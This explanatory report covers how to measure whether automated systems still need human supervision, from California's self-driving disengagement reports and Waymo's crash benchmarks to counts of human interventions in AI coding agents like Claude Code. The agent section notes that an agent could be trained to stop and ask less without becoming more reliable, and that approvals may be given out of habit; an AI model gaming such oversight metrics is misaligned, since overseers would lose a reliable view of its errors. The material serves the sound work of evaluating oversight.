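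Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Another method is to have two people review the same results without seeing each other's findings. Suppose the first finds 70 errors, the second finds 60, and 42 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 42 of the 60 errors the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 70%. The second caught 42 of the first's 70, or 60%. If the 70 errors the first reviewer found are 70% of the total, there are about 100 errors. The two reviewers found 88 of them between them and missed about 12.

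The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for anyone to catch, such as those in code that passes all the tests, more than 12 will have escaped, and both catch rates will be lower than they appear. An AI model could act as the second reviewer, but it may miss the same errors as the agent.

If the measured catch rate is low, the company should first try to make errors easier to see. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did far better when the failure was visible. An agent that prepares payments could flag every account the company has never paid before, so the reviewer doesn't have to spot them in a list of 200. If the catch rate stays low, the company should set the agent's permissions as though nobody were reviewing its work.

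## What do disengagement and intervention counts measure?

A company deciding whether a machine still needs a supervisor can start by counting how often the supervisor steps in. California required self-driving car companies to report such counts for more than a decade, then dropped the requirement in April 2026. Developers of software agents now publish similar figures, such as how often users interrupt an agent, and people can misread them in many of the same ways.

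### California's annual reports

California's rules defined a **disengagement** as a switch out of autonomous mode because the system had detected a failure or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. For a test car without a driver, it meant switching off the automation to protect the car's occupants or the public.

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, each company with a testing permit sent an annual report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. The company also listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

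Journalists and companies divided the miles by the disengagements to get "miles per disengagement". The last reports covered December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* gives these figures for three companies, which are now of historical interest:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
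| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

When the DMV released the data, it warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Ranking the companies by these figures would imply that Zoox's cars are three times as good as Waymo's and more than 90 times as good as Nuro's.

The figure is also a poor guide to one company's progress. Waymo's rose from 5,595 miles in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018 (Waymo, 2019) and 29,945 in 2020 (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). By 2025 it was about a third lower than in 2020, although Waymo was by then providing more than a million driverless passenger trips a month in California.

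The reports left out those trips because companies did not have to report disengagements once they had a permit for public service. When a car becomes good enough to carry the public on some streets, its miles there may no longer count in the test figures, leaving the harder miles. Miles per disengagement can then fall even though the cars are improving.

### Why the figures mislead

Apple's reported disengagement rate fell by a factor of about 6,000 in mid-2018, mainly because Apple changed what it counted. Until June 2018 it counted every driver takeover and every problem its software detected, which came to 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July it reported only "important" disengagements, which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It had 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles, according to AppleInsider's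 *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*.

The rule allowed both methods because someone had to judge when safety required a takeover. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the rule as too imprecise to produce uniform reports. Even the DMV, in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the repeal, wrote that companies had been required to report any deactivation, including routine ones, although the text of the rule covered only failures and takeovers that safety required.

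Routes also differ in difficulty. In 2019 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in suburbs or on motorways, according to Claims Journal (2020). Suppose two companies use identical cars that disengage once in 2,000 miles downtown and once in 50,000 miles on the motorway. If one company drives 90% of its miles downtown and the other drives 10%, the first will report about 2,200 miles per disengagement and the second about 14,700.

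Nobody could correct for this by calculating separate rates for streets and motorways from the reports, because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, complained that the metric encouraged companies to test on easier roads, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Waymo, by contrast, wrote in 2019 that it sought out difficult places, and that disengagements there were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems to fix.

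Cautious test drivers make a car look less reliable. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier study in which test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or because they did not trust the car enough. Apple told its drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities. This policy is sensible, but it produces more disengagements than letting drivers wait to see whether the car recovers.

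An inattentive driver lowers the count, because a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts isn't counted. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, told an interviewer that the metric creates an "odd incentive" by putting drivers under pressure, according to Claims Journal. If that pressure makes a driver hesitate to take over, the metric makes testing more dangerous.

Finally, each disengagement counts once in a table of miles per disengagement, whether it was harmless or serious. Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists. In October 2021, by contrast, software in a Pony.ai test car wrongly flagged a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location and shut down the automated driving. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April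 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Waymo tried to separate the two by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles and reports every real contact with another road user, along with the takeovers for which the simulation showed contact. This is much more informative than a raw count, but the result depends on how well the simulation predicts other people's behaviour, and Waymo was evaluating its own cars.

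The companies' objections to the metric were sound but partly self-serving. In 2019 Waymo announced that its disengagement rate had halved and wrote that a lower rate showed its cars were getting better. A year later it said the metric gave no relevant insight into its cars' capabilities. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the objections seemed disingenuous because companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of their disengagements.

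*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that disengagement reports could help a regulator monitor testing, but people used them to compare systems, which requires a common definition, similar conditions and a suitable measure of exposure. The written descriptions were probably the most useful part of the reports, and a table of miles per disengagement leaves them out.

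### What California requires now

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. It explained that it was ending disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report four main kinds of operating data:

- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely.
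- **Hard braking.** A test car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more.
- **Total miles.** Companies report the miles their cars drive autonomously, both in testing and in public service.

Companies must also send their crash reports to the state, whichever permit they hold. Under the rules, they had 120 days to set up the new reporting.

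The braking rule is the clearest improvement because a car's instruments can measure braking. The count therefore does not depend on how nervous the test driver is. It still needs interpretation because hard braking is sometimes good driving, such as when a car brakes for a child. The DMV limited the rule to faster roads partly to avoid collecting harmless manoeuvres.

The new rules may leave some important events unreported. A system failure must affect the car's ability to drive "on a sustained basis", so a company might not report a takeover after a working system misjudged a single cyclist. Under the old rule, the company should have reported that takeover if it was needed for safety. Companies had proposed system failures as the replacement measure. This doesn't make it a bad measure, but the DMV should check whether serious misjudgements are missing from the reports.

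Immobilisation counts have a similar gap. During the San Francisco power outage in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, but they eventually completed their trips. Under the rule, a stop counts as an immobilisation only if someone retrieves or drives the car, no matter how long it blocks the road.

### Did the cars improve between 2017 and 2019?

Even with a consistent definition, a count can fall by chance. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019 to see which companies had really improved. They used a **Poisson model**, a standard way to describe how many events occur when each happens independently:

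N ~ Poisson(x × exp(α + βt))

Here N is the number of disengagements a company reports in month t, and x is the number of miles its cars drive that month. The rest of the formula is the rate of disengagements per mile, which starts at a level set by α and changes by the same percentage every month. If the slope, β, is negative, the rate is falling. Because the model includes mileage, a company does not appear to get worse just because it drives more.

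Waymo's estimated slope was −0.021. Since exp(−0.021) is about 0.979, its rate fell by an estimated 2.1% a month, or about 40% over two years. The estimate suggests steady progress but is uncertain.

The **standard error** measures that uncertainty. Statisticians usually treat an estimate as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error away from zero. Waymo's slope has a standard error of 0.011 in the ordinary Poisson model, so it is already borderline at 1.9 standard errors below zero.

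The ordinary model also assumes that monthly counts vary only as much as independent events would. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so its counts should typically have differed from the trend by about three. Instead, they had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. This could happen if a difficult new route caused many disengagements in one month, because those events would share a cause.

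Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the excess, which was 2.03 for Waymo:

0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016

The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.052 to +0.010, so over two years the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress.

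The same correction left two companies with clear improvement:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope (β) | Corrected standard error | Estimated monthly change | Clear improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony.ai | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% | No |

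Waymo had the lowest rate of the four even though its trend was unclear. The analysis does not refute Waymo's 2019 announcement that its rate had halved from 2017 to 2018, because the data begin in December 2017. Zoox had driven relatively few miles, so its flat trend is weak evidence that its cars were not improving.

A trend that remains after the correction may not come from better cars. Cruise attributed its lower rate in the second half of 2019 to upgrades combined with revamped testing procedures, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. It had 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of the year. Its annual totals imply about 25 in the remaining 502,755 miles, so the miles per disengagement more than doubled. The Poisson model cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the procedures.

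### Interruptions, approvals and takeovers

A person using an agent can interrupt it, approve or refuse an action it proposes, or take over and finish the task by hand. These resemble what a test driver does, and counts of them have similar weaknesses.

Anthropic reported in its 2026 study of agent autonomy that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes it more likely that the agent really improved, although Anthropic used its own model to judge success.

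But a session is a poor unit of exposure because it can contain any amount of work. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. If the average session had shrunk from 20 turns to 12, interventions per turn would have stayed at about 0.27.

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in almost twice as many turns as new users do. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent works worse for them, because they approve fewer actions in advance and may also give it harder tasks. Similarly, a car's disengagement rate depends partly on whether it is tested downtown or on easier roads.

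Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. At least 19% involved no obvious fault: the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. The categories don't distinguish dangerous actions from trivial ones.

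Claude Code also stops by itself, much as a car's system can disengage without the driver. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops are to get approval before acting. A developer could train an agent to ask fewer questions and stop less often without making it more reliable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) raises the same problem for cars, since a company may change the threshold at which its system disengages.

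Approval rates are even less informative. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that figure doesn't show whether they checked each request or approved it out of habit. The number of requests also depends on the product's settings. When Anthropic made its automated check the default, user refusals could fall without any change in the agent, just as Apple's disengagement count fell when the company changed its definition of a disengagement.

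Human oversight is also less common on complex tasks. Anthropic's model identified signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. If people oversee the hardest tasks less often, a low number of interventions on those tasks is especially weak evidence of reliability.

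Takeovers are the hardest to count because a user who gives up on an agent may close the session and finish the work elsewhere, leaving a record that looks the same as that of a successful session.

### What an agent's log should record

Pan and colleagues argue that the Poisson model would work for agents too, but they found no public collection of field records that pairs agents' failures with exposure. To avoid the problems with California's reports, a company's log should contain:

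- **A fixed definition of each event**, such as "a person stopped a payment to the wrong account". If the definition changes, the company should start a new series.
- **Exposure for each class of action.** The company should compare stopped payments with attempted payments rather than with sessions.
- **The type and difficulty of every task**, including those where nobody intervened. California collected road types only for disengagements, which made them far less useful.
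- **The version of the whole system**, including the model, prompts, tools and permission settings, so that a change in the product does not look like a change in reliability.
- **The kind of supervision.** The log should show whether a person was approving each action, watching or absent, as well as who stopped the agent and why.
- **The likely result without the intervention.** The company can sometimes replay the action on a test copy of its systems, as Waymo did in simulation, and assign a severity class.
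- **Errors that nobody stopped**, which the company can estimate by checking a random sample of the remaining work.

The company that runs an agent usually has the only complete log. Lin and colleagues point out that such a company may be the only one able to make a good comparison, but it also has an interest in the result. It should therefore publish its definitions and methods, and let outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

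Errors that nobody stopped can easily outnumber the interventions. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 payments and staff stop 40 of them, but only six of the 40 were going to the wrong account. The company then checks a random 500 of the 9,960 payments that went through and finds two that went to the wrong account. This suggests about 40 such errors among all the payments that went through, although two errors are too few for a precise estimate. Adding the six that staff caught would give an error rate of about 46 in 10,000. Counting every intervention would have given 40, or six if the company counted only the justified ones, and neither count would have shown that staff were missing most of the errors.

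## What was required before the safety driver was removed, and how have driverless cars done since?

California collected disengagement reports for years but never required a particular disengagement rate before a company could remove the test driver. Regulators have instead asked for test miles, a written argument that the car is safe, or driving at least as good as a careful person's. None of the California, British or United Nations standards sets a maximum crash rate. Useful crash rates became available only after cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and almost all of them are for Waymo's cars.

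### Test miles and a safety case

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs a permit to test with a driver, then a permit to test without one, and finally a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Until April 2026, the company did not have to drive a minimum distance before moving to the next phase. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it must now complete 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

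Companies can drive most of the heavy vehicles' miles outside California, because only 100,000 in each phase must be driven in the state, as the California State Assembly noted. A vehicle that stays below 25 miles an hour needs only 10,000 miles with a driver. Heavy trucks need more miles because they can do far more harm than slow shuttles. Driverless trucks must keep to specified routes and may not carry hazardous materials or bulk liquids.

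The 50,000-mile minimum for a light vehicle is low. Waymo estimates that people driving in its cities have about four injury crashes per million miles, so most would complete 50,000 miles without one. The rule keeps out companies that have barely tested, but meeting it doesn't show that a car is safer than a human driver.

The company must therefore also submit a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In California, the safety case must cover the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's operations. In one small part, the company might claim that the car can still stop safely if its main steering motor fails. It would argue that a backup motor takes over, and its evidence would include track tests in which engineers disabled the main motor at different speeds.

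Waymo builds its safety case around the claim that its service poses no unreasonable risk. It divides possible hazards among the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new version of the system against them before release. This process is much closer to a reliability threshold than a mileage total is. Its weakness is that Waymo writes the argument itself, and any hazard nobody thought of will be missing from both the claims and the tests.

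By June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver in California, but only six had received permits to test without one.

### Taking back part of a permit

Under California's earlier rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it hard to respond to moderate problems. In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could not order Cruise to shrink its fleet, so it persuaded the company to halve it.

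On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding it. A regulator that relies on a company's evidence has little choice but to revoke the permit in this situation, because it can no longer trust the rest of the company's safety case.

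The April 2026 rules let the DMV limit a fleet's size, its hours, or the areas, roads and weather in which it operates. The DMV can also order a company to put a person back in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

Waymo's operating domain narrowed in November 2026, when California regulators called its cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways and barred them from those roads after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States.

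The restriction is consistent with Waymo's good crash record, because the company's published comparison leaves out freeways, where it had too few miles to compare statistically. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars handle roadworks at 65 miles an hour, so it makes sense to treat the two as separate domains.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (*Statement of safety principles*, 2024) requires the transport secretary to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

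The bodies that review the law in England, Wales and Scotland considered three standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and anything safer than the average driver. The draft principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) adopt the first. Ministers consider this a higher standard than the average, which includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired.

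They also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. British trials are too small to produce enough data, and the quality of local crash records varies. Collision figures would also arrive too late to inform a decision about a car that is not yet on the road.

The draft instead contains ten principles, most of which describe good driving, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and taking care around cyclists. Britain's driving test agency has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. An examiner can check behaviour before a car enters service, which is an advantage over waiting for crash figures.

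The approach assumes that a car which behaves like a careful and competent driver will be as safe as one. This assumption is less certain for a machine than for a person. An examiner can reasonably expect someone who drives well through a busy town to understand a row of traffic cones, but a machine might drive through the town equally well and still misread the cones.

Britain has not yet put the standard into effect. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Uber and the British company Wayve kept drivers on board when they launched the country's first autonomous rides in London in September (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*).

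A new United Nations regulation uses almost the same phrase, "competent and careful". It requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing safety, monitor their cars after release and fit equipment that records safety data (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They must also submit a safety case and combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, 2026).

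The rules depend more on this evidence than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it decides what counts as a competent and careful driver. Two manufacturers could therefore claim to meet the same standard while defining that driver differently. The approval authority will have to decide whether each definition is demanding enough.

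The UN's vehicle forum approved the regulation in June 2026. It will take effect in early 2027, at the end of a six-month objection period, unless more than a fifth of countries object, according to the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month when the forum approved it. A parallel regulation under a separate treaty passed on 24 June with support from the United States and China (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

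### Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its latest release compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
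| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 183 and 1,024. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for one.

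The improvement varies greatly by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes.

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so in many of these another driver may have hit a Waymo car from behind. The automation could still have caused some of them, because a car that brakes for no good reason can cause a rear-end crash without being legally at fault. Federal regulators investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking in 2023 and closed the case the next year after a software recall.

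In an earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles, up to October 2023. Waymo's rate was 0.41 per million miles, so this result depended on about three crashes. The reduction is now 82%, based on 38 times as many miles. Waymo has since changed how it calculates the human benchmark, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable, but a similar result over so many more miles is reassuring.

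Crash counts can mislead without mileage. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

### Matching the human drivers

Waymo cannot simply divide national crash totals by national mileage. Operators of driverless cars have had to report far more minor crashes than people usually do, and a taxi fleet spends much of its time on busy city streets. Waymo adjusts the comparison in several ways:

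- **Outcome.** The main results cover only crashes with an injury or an open airbag, which police and company records both identify fairly well.
- **Vehicle and road.** The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, without freeways.
- **Place.** Waymo takes crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, then gives each area a weight equal to its share of Waymo's miles.
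- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because police never hear about an estimated 32% of them. It makes no such adjustment for the other outcomes.

The weighting by place can change the result. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown. Their average is:

0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 per million miles

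If a taxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, people driving in the same places would have:

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 per million miles

A fleet with four crashes per million miles would look 25% worse than the city's average driver, even though it crashes 23% less often than people driving in the same areas.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

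The adjustment for unreported crashes is less certain, because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. Without it, the human rate for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, rather than 82% lower.

The benchmark doesn't account for time of day, because the available mileage records are annual averages, and people crash more often late at night. It also doesn't account for Waymo's cars being newer than most, but this explains very little of the difference. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

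The percentages also depend heavily on how often local human drivers crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but it is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco (6.71) and 71% lower in Phoenix (1.95).

Finally, the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic. It is too lenient for Britain's draft standard, under which any comparison should be with attentive, unimpaired drivers who obey traffic rules. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It does compare its cars with a simulated driver of this kind before release.

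### A check by insurers' researchers

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

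The researchers began with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had sent to the federal government. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without an actual crash, which left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and kept the 22% that met this test. These included any crash in which an airbag opened, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

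Sixty-four of the remaining crashes involved a Waymo car with no driver. The method depends on judgement, but it probably doesn't favour Waymo. People don't report around half of their crashes, including many they should, so police records understate how often human drivers crash.

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more: 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's 90% reduction covers only injuries, and the San Francisco result shows that the reduction across all crashes can be much smaller. Driverless cars may be better at preventing injuries than minor damage.

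### Empty cars, remote staff and self-published figures

A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be injured, but an empty driverless car has none. This could matter a great deal, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. It also notes that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they open have fallen by as much as injury crashes. The reply is convincing, and a deliberately harsh calculation supports it. Suppose half of all Waymo's miles were empty and an empty car could never hurt anyone. All the injury crashes would then have happened in the other half, at twice the published rate:

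2 × 0.67 = 1.34 per million miles

That is still 64% below the human benchmark of 3.77.

Waymo publishes the comparison itself and has an interest in the result. But federal rules require it to report the crashes, its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The agreement with IIHS on injury crashes is stronger support than any of these, but IIHS had to use the mileage that Waymo chose to publish, so the check was not completely independent.

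Critics also ask whether a car that gets help from remote staff is really driverless. Waymo replies that its staff give the car information when it meets an unusual situation, and that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. This reply is less conclusive than the one about empty cars, because the crash rate measures cars and staff working together. It shows that the service is safe, but not how safe the cars would be if nobody answered their requests.

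The help can also fail when many cars need it at once. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. California has since required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

Waymo's totals also combine every version of its hardware and software because, as the company explains, separate results would contain too few crashes to be informative. The record therefore supports Waymo's way of deciding when a version is ready, rather than the safety of any one version. Waymo uses the crash data to check its safety case after release.

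### Operators whose crash rate nobody can calculate

IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving Zoox cars, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive or whether a person was supervising during those miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS found that the other companies do not.

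Nobody outside Zoox can therefore tell whether ten crashes is a good record. Zoox reported fewer disengagements per test mile than Waymo in 2025, but that figure doesn't show whether its crash record is good. Other operators can't use Waymo's record as evidence of their own safety either, because it reflects Waymo's cars, staff and choice of streets.

California's new mileage reports should help, but the national data are still inadequate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Regulators could fix much of this at little expense by requiring every permit holder to report its driverless mileage.

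### Removing the physician in Utah

Utah's pilot program for new acne prescriptions reduces supervision in stages, much as California does for driverless cars, but the stages depend on the number of patients instead of miles. Nolla Health's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce reported in October 2026 that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

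The first stage is like a test drive with a driver at the wheel. The second stage has no good equivalent in road testing, because reviewing a crash the next day can't undo it. Later review is reasonable for an acne cream, which a patient can usually stop using, but it would be far less suitable for a drug whose first dose could be fatal.

If the AI made a harmful choice for one patient in 200, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the first 100 patients would be affected, so the later reviews have to find most of the uncommon mistakes. Doctronic's renewal pilot has longer stages, which makes sense because its drugs treat chronic conditions, where an error could do more harm than choosing the wrong cream.

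The weekly sample could also cover a smaller share of prescriptions as the service grows. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week, they see one in five when the AI writes 100 and one in 100 when it writes 2,000. Utah could prevent this by fixing the share that physicians check, at least until the error rate is well established. It should also decide in advance which findings would require physicians to approve every prescription again, much as California can order a company to put a person back in the car.

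## How much testing would show that a failure rate is low enough?

A machine with no recorded failures may be very reliable, or it may have had too little testing. The lower the failure rate someone wants to demonstrate, the more tests it takes. A few hundred tests without a failure are enough to demonstrate a rate below 1%, but demonstrating a rate below one in a billion takes billions.

### The rule of three

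If an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and its failures are independent, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 1% failure rate would complete 100 tasks without a failure about 37% of the time, so 100 tests without a failure are weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%.

Testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

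(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the **rule of three**. After n independent tests with no failures, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. A similar calculation gives the number of tests needed when a few of them fail:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
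|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | About 6.3 million |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.7 billion | About 6.3 billion |

These figures assume that the tester chooses the number of tests in advance. Suppose a company plans 299 tests but extends the run to 473 if it sees one failure. This gives an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time a second opportunity to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. If the company fixes the fault instead, it has a different agent and should start counting again.

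Allowing no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests. If the company plans 473 tests from the start and allows one failure, the same agent has about a 92% chance of passing.

"95% confidence" means that an agent worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that an agent that passes is good enough. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and a company tests 100 agents, of which 90 fail just over 1% of the time and ten never fail. On average, four or five of the 90 would pass along with the ten good ones, so nearly a third of the agents that pass would be worse than the limit.

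### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need:

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

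Showing that the cars are slightly safer than human drivers would take far longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a company would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If the rate were only 5% lower, the company would need 215 billion miles.

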